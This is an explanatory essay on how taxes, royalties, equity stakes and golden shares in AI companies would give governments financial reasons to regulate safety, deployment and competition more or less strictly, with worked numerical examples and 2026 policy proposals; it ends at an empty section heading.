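# Taxes, Royalties, Equity and Golden Shares: How Public Claims on AI Value Shape Regulation

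## What the state can claim and what it decides

A government that regulates artificial intelligence (AI) companies can also share in what they earn through a public claim, which is a legal right of the state to part of a company's income or value, or to a say in its decisions. A tax on profits is the most common kind. Governments also charge royalties on sales, own shares, and hold special shares that carry a veto. Once a government has such a claim, its rules affect its own income. A safety rule that delays a product delays the state's revenue from it, and a licence that opens a foreign market can bring money to the treasury as well as the seller. Do governments regulate differently as a result, and does that depend on the kind of claim they hold?

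In 2026, the Trump administration discussed voluntary government stakes in AI developers, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill to move half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offered the government 5% of its shares. All three were still proposals in November. President Trump's most recent comment on stakes in OpenAI and its rival Anthropic was "I might. Maybe I could do that", which Stan (2026) reported at the start of October in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The administration had already announced more than $30 billion of investments in other industries, across nearly 50 deals. After Democrats made gains in the midterm elections, Harder (2026), in *Democrats debate taking a page from Trump's economic playbook*, found them considering both closer scrutiny of those deals and similar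 deals of their own.

### Where AI value appears

AI value is the economic gain from making and using AI. It appears in AI companies' sales, profits and share prices, and in the gains of the people and businesses that use their products.

Sales are the easiest to measure. The British magazine Prospect puts the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in the tens of billions of dollars. But sales are a poor guide to new wealth because the same money can pass through several companies. Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry, invests in AI developers that spend the money on Nvidia's chips. Prospect argues that this makes it hard to tell a boom from a transfer between balance sheets.

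AI developers' computing costs have often exceeded their sales, leaving no profit. According to Prospect, OpenAI and Anthropic both appear to have struggled to turn a profit while spending hundreds of billions of dollars of investors' money on computers and energy. Anthropic reported a profit for the second quarter of 2026, but many industry watchers were sceptical. Companies such as Microsoft and Amazon make large profits, but mostly from other products, so a tax office would have to divide the whole group's accounts to isolate the profit from AI.

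Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect in the future, so a company can lose money and still be worth a great deal, and that value can disappear before anyone has collected it. OpenAI was valued at more than $850 billion in June (Financial News, 2026). Eight companies with large AI activities, including Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft, make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The same briefing compares the AI boom to the canal, railway and dot-com booms, in which heavy investment often came before a steep fall.

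Users gain the difference between what AI is worth to them and what they pay for it. A law firm that pays $1,000 for a tool and saves $5,000 of staff time gains $4,000, but the AI company's accounts show only the $1,000. The $4,000 becomes higher profits or wages at the law firm, or lower fees for its clients. Some of these gains come at others' expense. The Congressional Research Service reports that automated coding cut revenue at certain software companies in 2026 and led investors to sell their shares.

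### What each instrument reaches

A profit tax is a charge on revenue minus costs. It yields nothing while a company makes losses, and most tax systems let the company deduct those losses from later profits, so receipts can lag well behind the first profitable year.

A royalty, or revenue share, is a charge on sales that the seller owes whether or not it makes a profit. Rumage's *Trump Is Using Your Taxes to Boost Chipmaking and Rare Earths* describes how the Trump administration has taken such cuts of business deals alongside its share purchases.

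An equity stake is a holding of shares in a company, which gives the owner part of its profits and value and usually votes. A state can buy the shares, as the United States did with the chipmaker Intel in 2025, or it can levy a tax that companies pay in shares. The legal scholars Bearer-Friend and Polcz favour the tax. As Avi-Yonah (2026) summarises their case in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, the government would spend nothing on the shares, and because Congress would have to enact the tax, the holding would come with more accountability and with conflict-of-interest rules.

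A golden share is a special share that lets the state veto specified decisions and usually pays little or no income. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* describes how the US government took one in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the steelmaker.

To see the differences, suppose an AI developer sells $10 billion of services in a year, spends $12 billion and has a market value of $200 billion. Its customers are all businesses, and the services cut their costs by $25 billion.

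| Instrument | Value it reaches | What the state gets that year |
|---|---|---|
| Profit tax at 21% (the US federal rate) | Profits | Nothing from the developer, which made a loss |
| Royalty at 5% | Sales | $500 million |
| Equity stake of 5% | Share price, and profits through dividends | Shares worth $10 billion, but no cash unless the company pays a dividend or the state sells |
| Golden share | None directly | A veto over listed decisions |

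The customers are $15 billion better off after paying for the services. None of the four instruments collects any of that gain when applied to the developer, but the ordinary profit tax on the customers does. If they keep the whole gain as profit, the state collects $3.15 billion, more than six times the royalty. It collects no profit tax on the gain if competition forces them to pass it on to consumers through lower prices. A state that relies on a general profit tax therefore has a financial interest in the wide use of AI from any supplier, while a royalty on one developer, or shares in it, ties the state's receipts to how well that developer does.

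### What a further claim adds

Every country with a profit tax already has a claim on its AI companies. In profits alone, a small equity stake adds little to that claim. The federal government takes $21 of each $100 that an American company earns before tax. A 5% stake would entitle it to 5% of the remaining $79, or $3.95, which would raise its share by less than a fifth. The 50% stake in the Sanders bill would bring the government's total to $60.50, a larger share of the profits than all the private shareholders would have together.

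The comparison should also account for timing. Tax receipts from a loss-making developer are years away, and budgets don't show how a particular rule affected them. A listed share is priced every day, and a regulator's announcement can change that price within minutes. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculated that 2% of a company worth $3 trillion is $60 billion, and noted that the government would then have a financial incentive to help such companies grow.

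A stake also ties the state to particular companies. If a newcomer takes profitable customers from OpenAI, a government that owns OpenAI shares loses, while one that relies on taxes may lose nothing because it can tax the newcomer's profits. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, raised this objection in Semafor's *Debatable*, saying he did not want the government to have a vested interest in one or two companies and then find that a better one had come along. Owning shares in every significant developer would reduce the problem, but the portfolio would still exclude companies that do not exist yet.

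Equity and golden shares can also give the state votes and vetoes. A profit tax gives the tax office a right to see the accounts but no say in how the company is run.

### The three choices

The state makes three choices about AI companies: how strict to make safety rules, how fast to allow deployment, and how far to protect established companies from new competitors.

Safety rules set out what a developer must do to prevent harm. In a typical case today, a regulator keeps a finished model off the market until testers have checked whether it could, for example, help someone break into computer systems. The regulator can make the rule stricter by requiring more tests, a longer wait or heavier penalties. Trump threatened penalties for rogue AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) in the same interview in which he left open the idea of the government owning part of the companies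 that make them.

Deployment depends on whether the state permits a company to build a data centre on a given site, or to sell a given product in a given country. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *America, Incorporated* notes that the US government has controlled exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The Department of Commerce decides which sales to license. Commerce also has the most deals in the government's portfolio, 17 of the 30 that Patterson and Mallaby counted in July 2026 in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. In AI, the government's roles as regulator and shareholder have already nearly overlapped. *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies* (Mueller, 2026) reported that the secretaries of the Treasury and of Commerce discussed where the government should put shares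 in AI companies before it imposed export controls on Anthropic, a leading AI developer.

Incumbents often gain protection as a side effect of a rule with another purpose. Suppose every developer of a powerful model had to pay $50 million for a yearly audit. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but half of revenue for an entrant with sales of $100 million, which may never launch as a result. The state can also protect incumbents openly, by closing the market to foreign rivals or steering its purchases towards a favoured supplier.

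A government can be strict in one of these choices and lenient in another. For example, it may write strict safety rules but quickly grant permits to everyone who meets them. It may also write rules that look strict but suit the largest companies, so the number of rules in force is a bad measure of how hard a government is on the companies it partly owns.

### Two rival expectations

Many commentators expect a stake to make the state lenient because of its fiscal exposure, the change in its receipts or assets caused by one of its own regulatory decisions. Prospect argues that a government holding hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would have a strong incentive to see those companies succeed and a strong disincentive to regulate them aggressively. The magazine suggests that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, may regard a 5% stake as cheap insurance against rules that would slow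 the company down, and that it might even lead to a ban on Chinese models. Such a ban would favour the company even though it would add regulation. Mallaby raises a worse possibility, that a government might help a company it partly owns even where doing so harms national security.

Prospect's supporting example is Norway, which has a fund of more than $2 trillion built on oil revenue and continues to license drilling in the Arctic. The example supports an argument about shares less well than it seems to, because the fund invests in thousands of companies worldwide to make Norway less dependent on oil, and those holdings would give the country little reason to drill. The incentive comes from the revenue the state collects from petroleum itself. Jobs and exports are also reasons to drill, and they would exist without any public claim.

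Others expect the opposite, that a stake will give the state the information and power to be strict. The Sanders bill rests on this expectation. McNeal (2026) explained in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* that the bill would give the government voting rights and board seats along with its shares, and that an independent commission could block decisions that hurt the public. The mechanism is plausible because an outside regulator depends largely on what a company discloses, while a director can see test results, budgets and launch plans before a product is public. A shareholder with enough votes can also stop a launch without writing a rule or defending it in court. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) make a similar but broader case for public stakes in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* and accuse critics of overlooking the civic benefits.

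How much the state learns from an equity stake depends on the terms. A 5 percent stake without a board seat gives it little information beyond the company's published reports. Even if the state has a seat, directors owe duties to the company that limit what they may pass on to a regulator. The state may also use its power over a company for purposes other than safety. The libertarian Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* warns that agencies could use regulation, procurement and export controls to pick winners. Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, shares Sanders's alarm about the concentration of wealth and power in AI but proposes a very different remedy.

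Studying equity stakes alone cannot show which of the two expectations is right, because a stake gives the state both money and power. A royalty brings income without a vote, so if money makes regulators lenient, they should be more lenient toward industries that pay royalties. A golden share brings a veto but almost no income, so if power makes the state strict, governments that hold one should use it for safety or security, not merely to keep a factory open. A profit tax is the baseline, since nearly every government has one, whatever else it owns.

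## What each claim makes the state gain or lose

A government can estimate its fiscal exposure to a rule before adopting it. It needs a forecast of how the rule will change a company's revenue and profit, and a formula for each public claim it holds:

- Profit tax: t × profit, where t is the tax rate and profit means profit before tax.
- Royalty: r × revenue, where r is the royalty rate.
- Equity stake, as yearly income: a × (1 − t) × profit, where a is the fraction of the shares that the state owns. The factor (1 − t) is there because shareholders own only what remains after tax.
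- Equity stake, as an asset: the yearly income above × the price-earnings multiple, which is the ratio of a company's market value to its yearly profit after tax.
- Golden share: nothing.

To find the effect of a rule, put the change in revenue or profit into the formula in place of the total.

The yearly figure for equity is the state's share of the profit, not cash it receives. AI companies do not usually pay dividends, and Avi-Yonah points out that each sale of shares to raise money would shrink the state's holding.

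### A testing rule in numbers

A hypothetical company has revenue of $40 billion a year and costs of $28 billion, leaving a profit of $12 billion. The government then requires it to test every new model for dangerous abilities before release, which costs $1 billion a year. Because new models come out later, the company also loses $4 billion of revenue a year, but it saves $1 billion on running computers to serve customers. Its profit falls by $4 billion a year.

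In a milder version of the rule, the company can run the tests while it finishes each model, so no release is late. Revenue stays the same, and profit falls by the $1 billion cost of compliance.

| Claim | State's loss if the rule delays releases | State's loss if the rule adds only the $1 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| Profit tax of 21% | $0.84 billion a year | $0.21 billion a year |
| Royalty of 5% | $0.20 billion a year | Nothing |
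| Equity stake of 5%, as income | $0.158 billion a year | $0.04 billion a year |
| Equity stake of 5%, as an asset at 25 times earnings | $3.95 billion, once | $0.99 billion, once |
| Golden share | Nothing | Nothing |

The $3.95 billion, the largest number in the table, is a fall in the value of an asset, while the tax loss recurs every year. Multiplying the yearly tax loss by the same 25 gives $21 billion. The multiple assumes that investors expect the lower profit to last. If the rule delayed sales for one year and profit then recovered, the stake would lose about $0.158 billion in value.

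A royalty gives the state a reason to prefer safety rules that raise a company's costs over rules that reduce its sales. Suppose the government can either make the company spend $3 billion on audits, which would leave its sales unchanged, or delay one product, which would cut its sales by $2 billion and its running costs by $1 billion. The audits would reduce profit by $3 billion and the delay by $1 billion. A state with only a 5% royalty would still prefer the audits, because it would lose nothing from them and $0.10 billion from the delay. A state with only a 21% profit tax would prefer the delay, which would cost it $0.21 billion rather than $0.63 billion. The royalty therefore gives the state a reason to choose testing and paperwork even where only a delay would prevent the harm.

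Some safety work pays for itself and causes none of these losses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI to other businesses. Those businesses bear costs when the AI is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer AI, and the developer invests in safety without a rule requiring it. In the paper's model, audits and fines raise that investment further, but they reduce the profits from using AI and might slow its adoption, as in the example here. Subsidies raise both safety investment and profits but cost public money. A state that taxes profits would recover part of that money.

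### The state as silent partner

A profit tax gives the state nearly the same financial interest as shares without votes. *Proportional Income Taxation and Risk-Taking* (Domar and Musgrave, 1944) showed that a tax's effect on an investor's risk depends on how it treats losses. In a 1945 version of the argument, Domar and Musgrave wrote that "Congress appoints the Treasury as [the investor's] partner". Suppose a project will either earn or lose $100 million. With a 21% tax and a full refund for losses, the state collects $21 million in the good case and pays $21 million in the bad one. The investor gains or loses $79 million, the same as if they had sold 21% of the project. Without any refund, the investor gains $79 million or loses the full $100 million, so the state shares only in the gains.

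Most real tax systems lie between the two cases. Companies usually deduct their losses from later profits, so the state pays its share of a loss late, or never if the company fails first. When a company can also deduct the whole cost of an investment in the year it makes it, the state becomes a partner in the investment. A profitable company that builds a $1 billion data centre and deducts the cost at once saves $210 million in tax. The state has in effect paid for 21% of the building, and it will collect 21% of what the building earns. Morrow (2017), in *Government as Investor*, observes that the government does not choose these investments, cannot sell them, and lacks the protections that investors normally negotiate.

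The law professor Louis Kaplow described the tax claim as nonvoting shares whose owner is a "silent partner". Beylin (2010), in *Tax Authority as Regulator and Equity Holder*, notes that the tax authority cannot vote for directors, threaten managers with the sale of its interest to a more demanding owner, or pay them a bonus out of tax receipts, and that directors owe it no fiduciary duty (the legal duty to look after shareholders' interests).

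Because the two claims are so alike, the economist Dean Baker proposes swapping one for the other. Companies would give the government non-voting shares roughly equal to the tax rate, so a 28% rate would become 28% of the shares. The government would then receive the same dividends, and the same price in a buyback or takeover, as everyone else. Such a swap would leave the state's fiscal exposure almost unchanged. The proposals for stakes in AI companies would add shares to the tax instead. The state's total share of each dollar of profit is then

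s = t + a × (1 − t)

With a 21% tax and a 5% stake, the state's share of pre-tax profit, s, is 24.95%. The US government's 9.9% stake in Intel raises s to about 28.8%. *When the State Joins the Cap Table* (Iqbal, 2026) notes that this stake came without a board seat or special rights to information, and that the government agreed to generally vote with Intel's board. On paper, the stake is close to another tax of the same size. Since the 21% tax already gives the state a larger share of profit than a 5% stake would, anyone who thinks such a stake in an AI company would corrupt its regulator has to explain why the tax has not already done so.

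Tax avoidance is part of the explanation. Shareholders who reduce a company's tax bill do so at the state's expense, as Kaplow noted. An equity stake adds proportionally more to the state's share when the company pays little tax. If accounting cuts the effective tax rate to 10%, a 5% stake raises the state's share from 10% to 14.5%, an increase of almost half. For a developer with large losses to deduct, the shares may be the only one of the state's two claims with any present value.

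### Why shares might weigh more than their size

In the example with the testing rule, the state loses 5.3 times as much through the tax as through the stake. The stake would influence officials as much as the tax does only if they cared roughly five times as much about a dollar lost on the shares as about a dollar lost in tax. They might, because a loss on listed shares is easier to see than a loss of tax.

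The Intel stake shows how visible the state's gains and losses can be. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, follows the value of the 433.3 million shares that the government agreed to buy at $20.47 each in August 2025. They were worth about $61 billion on June 22, 2026, when Intel's price reached a record. On July 2 Trump told CNBC, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months". Even at the record price, the gain was about $52 billion, and by November 6 the shares were worth about $24 billion. At that price, a one-day move of 1% changes the value of the government's holding by $240 million, and anyone can look it up.

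Trump's "we" also shows how shares give an official something to take credit for. A president who has announced a profit on a company will find it harder to approve a rule that turns the profit into a loss. Avi-Yonah describes the opposite political risk. If an AI company that the state partly owns causes serious harm, voters may blame the government for not stopping it, which would make a visible stake a reason for strictness. But the share price falls on the day a strict rule comes out, while the accident that a weak rule allows may come years later or never.

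The same price swings make the share price a poor measure of any particular rule's effect. Intel's price fell 60% between June and November. Phillips traces most of the fall to two weeks in which Intel published a quarterly outlook and the rest of the chip industry fell too. A $3.95 billion loss from a safety rule would be hard to detect in a $37 billion swing unless the price fell right after the rule was announced. An unlisted company has no daily share price. Iqbal values 5% of OpenAI at about $42.6 billion, based on a March 2026 fundraising round, and a new rule would not change that figure until investors next valued the company.

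An equity stake ties the state's gains and losses to a particular company. Intel's share price jumped in August 2025 on the news that Trump was considering a stake, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump has no business taking a stake in Intel*. The piece also warned that the White House would have reason to push other companies to use Intel's chips. Investors may have expected government protection or only government money, so the jump alone does not prove that they expected favours.

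### Speed: who gets paid first

A royalty gives the state more reason than a profit tax to allow fast deployment, because revenue arrives before profit. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. A 21% profit tax would have raised nothing that year, and the company would save about $1.3 billion in future tax if it could deduct the whole loss later. A 5% royalty would have raised $160 million. In May 2026, Anthropic was approaching its first profitable quarter, with revenue running at nearly $47 billion a year. At that rate, a 5% royalty would raise about $2.35 billion a year.

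A state that collects royalties gains from an early launch even if the product loses money. With a profit tax, an early launch at a loss reduces the state's later receipts, and the state gains only if the launch eventually leads to larger profits. With shares, the state gains as soon as investors expect those profits, which may be on the day it grants a permit.

The difference matters most to officials who expect to leave office soon. Mancur Olson (1993) argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* that a ruler who expects a short reign will seize any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield in that time. Elected officials cannot do that, but they face a milder form of the same incentive. A minister with three years left has little to gain from a profit tax on a developer that will lose money for the next five. Royalties on its sales would arrive before the minister leaves,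 and so would a rise in its share price.

Shares also give a state more reason than a royalty does to consider the long term. A share price reflects profits that investors expect long after the current minister has left office, so a decision that damages the company in ten years can reduce the value of the stake today. If a rushed launch would probably end in a scandal that drove customers away, a state with shares has a reason to wait, while a state with a royalty might collect the money and leave the scandal to a later government. This works only for harm to the company itself. Limited liability caps shareholders' losses at the value of their shares, so the price leaves out much of the damage a dangerous model could do to everyone else.

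### Entry: one company, one industry or the whole economy

A claim's effect on the protection of incumbents depends on how many companies it covers. Suppose an entrant takes a quarter of the sales that the invented company, the incumbent, had before the testing rule. The incumbent charged $10 billion for those services, the entrant charges $8 billion, and either company spends $7 billion to provide them. The incumbent loses $3 billion of profit, the entrant earns $1 billion, and the customers, which are all businesses, keep the $2 billion they save as profit.

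| Companies in which the state owns 5% | Change in their total profit | Change in the state's yearly income | Change in the stake's paper value at 25 times earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The incumbent alone | −$3 billion | −$0.119 billion | −$2.96 billion |
| Every AI company | −$2 billion | −$0.079 billion | −$1.98 billion |
| Every company in the country | None | None | None |

A state that owns a stake in only the incumbent loses almost $3 billion on paper if it lets the entrant in. The ordinary profit tax belongs in the bottom row because it also covers the entrant and the customers. If the customers were households, total profit would fall by $2 billion and the state would lose tax revenue, although the country would be no poorer.

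A claim on every AI company removes the state's financial reason to prefer one developer to another. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) reports that Altman floated the idea that every leading AI company should hand over 5% of its shares. The Sanders bill would go further and cover each newcomer once its AI sales reach $200 million a year. But the state would still lose money when competition lowers prices, because the whole industry earns less, so it would have a financial reason to tolerate high prices. A royalty has the same effect. In this example, revenue from a 5% royalty would fall by $0.50 billion if it covered only the incumbent and by $0.10 billion if it covered all AI sales.

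By December 1, 2026, the US government held stakes in 41 companies, from small mining firms to Intel, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. These holdings are still far from an economy-wide claim, because officials choose each company, and the companies they leave out compete with the ones the government partly owns.

A claim's breadth also affects how much the state gains from safety rules. Suppose the testing rule, which costs the developer $4 billion of profit a year, prevents cyberattacks that would cost other businesses $5 billion a year. With a 21% tax on all companies, the state loses $0.84 billion from the developer but keeps $1.05 billion from the others, so the rule improves its budget by $0.21 billion. With a 5% stake in the developer alone, it loses $0.158 billion and gains nothing, so the rule looks like a bad investment to the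 manager of the stake even though it raises tax revenue.

Olson called a claim on a large part of a whole economy an encompassing interest. In his theory, a roving bandit takes everything, while one who settles and expects to stay gains by leaving people enough to keep producing and by paying for order and other public goods that make them richer. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) put this theory into mathematical form. The essay *How to think about democracy and autocracy in 2023* gives the example of a ruler who takes a third of national income and spends on public goods until the last dollar adds three dollars to that income, because the ruler collects only one of the three. An efficient government would keep spending until the last dollar added only one. A ruling majority does better than the ruler because its members also earn part of the untaxed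 income. If they earn half of it, they receive a third of any gain through taxes and another third as their own income, so they stop spending when the last dollar adds $1.50.

The arithmetic assumes a government that cares only about its own revenue, so it overstates the problem for a democracy. But it helps explain why a narrow stake is a worse guide to policy than a broad tax, since a narrower claim captures less of a rule's benefits. If a state with an economy-wide tax also acquires shares in one developer, it has reason to give more weight to that developer's profits but no more weight to everyone else's losses.

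### A decision rule for safety

Money is only one of the things that move officials. To see how much a claim changes a decision, let B be the yearly benefit to the public of a safety rule and L the yearly profit that the company loses because of it. Officials already give the company's losses some weight, w. If they ignore the costs, w is 0. If they count a dollar lost by the company as equal to a dollar of public benefit, w is 1. If lobbying or fear of job losses makes them care more than that, w is above 1. The state's own share of the loss is s × L, and officials give public money an extra weight, f, on top. They adopt the rule if

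B > (w + f × s) × L

If a rule costs L, a fair regulator would adopt it whenever its benefit exceeds L. Some extra weight on public money is reasonable, because raising a dollar from other taxes costs the economy more than a dollar. But f may be much larger than this justifies when the loss is visible and embarrassing. For a royalty, s is the royalty rate times the revenue lost, divided by the profit lost. In the examples here, s is 5% for the rule that delays releases and zero for the rule that adds only a compliance cost.

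For the delaying rule, L is $4 billion. With f set at 1, officials would require at least the following yearly benefit before adopting it:

| Weight on company losses | No claim | 21% tax | 21% tax and 5% stake | 21% tax and 50% stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 (ignores costs) | Any benefit | $0.84 billion | $1.00 billion | $2.42 billion |
| w = 1 (counts them fully) | $4.00 billion | $4.84 billion | $5.00 billion | $6.42 billion |
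| w = 1.5 (overweights them) | $6.00 billion | $6.84 billion | $7.00 billion | $8.42 billion |

A regulator who ignores the company's costs would adopt a rule worth $2 billion to the public even if it cost the company $4 billion. The tax and a 5% stake together are too small to prevent this. With the tax and a 50% stake, the state would lose $2.42 billion, more than the rule is worth to the public, so the regulator would reject it. A large tax can have the same effect, as in Norway, where the state takes 78% of petroleum profits.

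Investors sometimes fear that a government will let them build a business and then take the profits through regulation or tax. Perotti (1995), in *Credible Privatization*, used that fear to explain why governments often hand over control of a state company quickly but sell its shares slowly. A government that does not intend to interfere can make its promise more believable by keeping a passive stake, because it would then bear part of the loss if it did interfere. Evidence from telephone companies that governments sold in several rounds casts doubt on whether this signal works in practice.

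The same claim does harm when the regulator already gives the company too much weight. If w is 1.5 and a rule is worth $7.5 billion a year to the public, almost twice its cost, officials adopt it with only the tax or with a 5% stake. With a 50% stake they reject it, and the public loses $3.5 billion a year. Governments worried about losing an AI race, or dependent on a few developers for military systems, may already give AI companies too much weight.

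At f = 1 the 5% stake changes the decision only for rules worth between $6.84 billion and $7.00 billion, so its direct financial effect is slight. Still, a contributor to Tech Policy Press shares Prospect's view that a company may find offering shares a cheap way to escape harsh rules. At 25 times earnings, the invented company is worth $237 billion without the testing rule and $158 billion with it, so a 50% chance of the rule gives an expected value of $197.5 billion. Giving away 5% of the shares then benefits the other shareholders if it lowers that chance to less than about 37%. Moving the threshold by $0.16 billion would rarely lower it that much, so a company making such an offer must be counting mainly on goodwill and political attention, which would raise w or f.

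## Taxes on profits and on AI use

A government can share in AI value through taxes, without owning anything. Since 2025, economists, members of Congress and AI companies have proposed several new taxes on profits, household spending or the use of AI. AI use would be measured in computing power or in tokens, the small units of text or other data that a model processes and that developers use to price their services. Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* is also an excise tax in form, but the companies would pay it in shares.

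### Profits and excess profits

A profit tax is a percentage of profit (sales minus costs), so a developer cannot easily pass it on to its customers. If a price of $20 a month gives the largest profit before tax, it also gives the largest profit after a 21% tax. In the long run a profit tax can discourage investment, which may lead to higher prices or fewer products.

The main way to avoid the tax is to move profit abroad. An American developer can transfer the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and pay the subsidiary for using them. The payment counts as a cost at home and as profit abroad. Capital is far more mobile than labour, as *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes, so many capital taxes would need international cooperation. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a collection of policy ideas mostly from outside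 experts, includes a proposal from the tax expert David Gamage. Governments would treat a multinational as a single company and divide its profits among countries according to where its customers are, so moving the rights to a model would not reduce its tax.

An excess-profits tax takes an extra share of profits above the normal return, the minimum that investors need to put up money. Economists call profits above that minimum rents. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, recommend taxing rents heavily where a government can identify them, because the investment would have gone ahead anyway.

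In theory, a cash-flow tax can tax only profits above the normal return. The company deducts the full cost of an investment at once, cannot deduct interest, and gets a refund if it makes a loss. Suppose investors need a 10% return, and a developer spends $1 billion on a data centre that brings in $1.1 billion a year later. At a rate of 21%, the state gives up $210 million and then collects $231 million. It earns 10%, like any other investor, and takes nothing extra. If the data centre brings in $1.5 billion, the state collects $315 million. The additional $84 million is 21% of the $400 million above the normal return.

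In AI, rent is hard to tell apart from a reward for risk. Suppose ten developers invest $10 billion each, nine lose everything, and the tenth gets back $110 billion. Together they earned a normal 10% return, but a tax office that looks only at the winner finds $99 billion of excess profit. An excess-profits tax of 40% would take almost $40 billion from an industry that earned no rent. Tax refunds for the nine losers would solve the problem, but Korinek and Lockwood think it is difficult to treat gains and losses equally in practice.

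These proposals are still vague. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in January 2026 that a progressive tax could target AI companies' outsize profits. At the time, most companies that only built models were losing large amounts of money (Fortune, 2026). The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes raising the international minimum tax for the most profitable companies, which would reduce their incentive to move profits to low-tax countries. Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel of the Tax Policy Center, an American research group, are doubtful about such taxes. They argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that today's tax system would struggle to capture windfalls and that any real revenue may be years away.

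### Tokens and computing power

A token tax raises money from the first sale. Amodei proposed one in an interview with Axios in May 2025. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), he suggested that the government could take 3% of the revenue from model use and redistribute it. Anthropic alone would pay about $1.4 billion a year at its May 2026 sales rate.

Amodei has since become less specific. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax to fund long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. It also calls for a government power to block dangerous models. In a framework published the same month, Anthropic (2026) lists levies on tokens, computing power or revenue as possible measures if unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, but the company does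 not yet advocate any of them.

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act with two colleagues on August 6, 2026. A large AI company would owe 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is greater. The rates would rise when unemployment went above 5%. Casar explained the double test in a New York Times interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog. Tokens have no fixed size, so a developer that owed a fixed charge per token could halve its tax by making each token hold twice as much text, while revenue is harder to redefine.

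Some users run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own machines and never pay an AI developer. Under the bill, a company running such a model would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. An inspector would then have to establish why the company employs fewer people. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, proposes a three-stage audit to enforce them.

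A tax on sales also misses AI that a company runs for itself, such as a search company's use of its own model in its own data centres to answer queries. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, has proposed a tax on data centres that deals with this. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would charge operators a low single-digit percentage of their gross receipts. For the largest operators, such as those with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets, the tax office would also estimate what the receipts should have been by adding part of the cost of buildings and machines to yearly costs such as rent, wages and electricity, plus a profit markup. It would tax the estimate if it was higher than actual receipts. The staff have not decided how to treat data centres abroad that serve American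 customers.

Sellers with thin margins have to pass such taxes on to customers. A company that sells $100 of computing and spends $98 to provide it makes $2. A 3% tax on receipts takes $3, which is 150% of its profit. Michel (2026) bases the warning in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100* on this arithmetic. The company has to raise its prices or close, while a rival that makes $30 on every $100 can absorb the tax. A tax on sales can therefore protect incumbents if they have higher margins than entrants, unless it exempts small sellers.

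Business customers pass the cost on again by raising their own prices. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax tokens only when final consumers buy them. They classify a tax on computing hardware as a tax on capital because it discourages companies from building data centres. They would reserve it mainly for a later stage when AI systems own and use a growing share of the economy's resources. Gordon and Patel add that a tax on the computing power used for training would raise less revenue as training became more efficient.

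### Household spending

Most broad consumption taxes are value-added taxes (VATs). Suppose the rate is 10%, an AI developer sells $100 of services to a law firm, and the firm sells $500 of advice to a household. The developer charges the firm $10 of VAT and sends it to the tax office. The firm charges the household $50 of VAT, subtracts the $10 it has already paid, and sends the other $40. The tax office receives $50 in total, which is 10% of the pre-tax price of the advice. The household bears the tax, and the VAT does not raise the firm's cost of using AI.

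A VAT raises money from the first sale to a household, even if every company involved is losing money. It is harder to avoid than a profit tax because the firm needs a record of the developer's $10 to claim its deduction, and the tax office can check that record against the developer's accounts. According to Anthropic's 2025 paper, 37 of the 38 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, have a VAT; the United States does not.

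Korinek and Lockwood prove that a constant consumption tax at rate c has the same effect as taxing wages at c/(1 + c) and taxing existing wealth once at the same rate. With a consumption tax of 25%, both rates are 20%. A worker who earns $100 can buy goods priced at $80 before tax, and so can a shareholder who sells $100 of AI shares. The tax therefore reaches AI fortunes without reducing the reward for new investment.

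A VAT reaches those fortunes only when their owners spend them, and it misses what people do for themselves. Someone who writes a will with a $20 chatbot subscription instead of paying a lawyer $500 pays VAT on $20, although the other $480 will be taxed if they spend it on something else. If AI systems one day used most resources for purposes that never reached human consumers, even a broad VAT would raise too little. For that case, Korinek and Lockwood derive a yearly tax on the systems' capital equal to the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4%.

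### How the taxes affect the three choices

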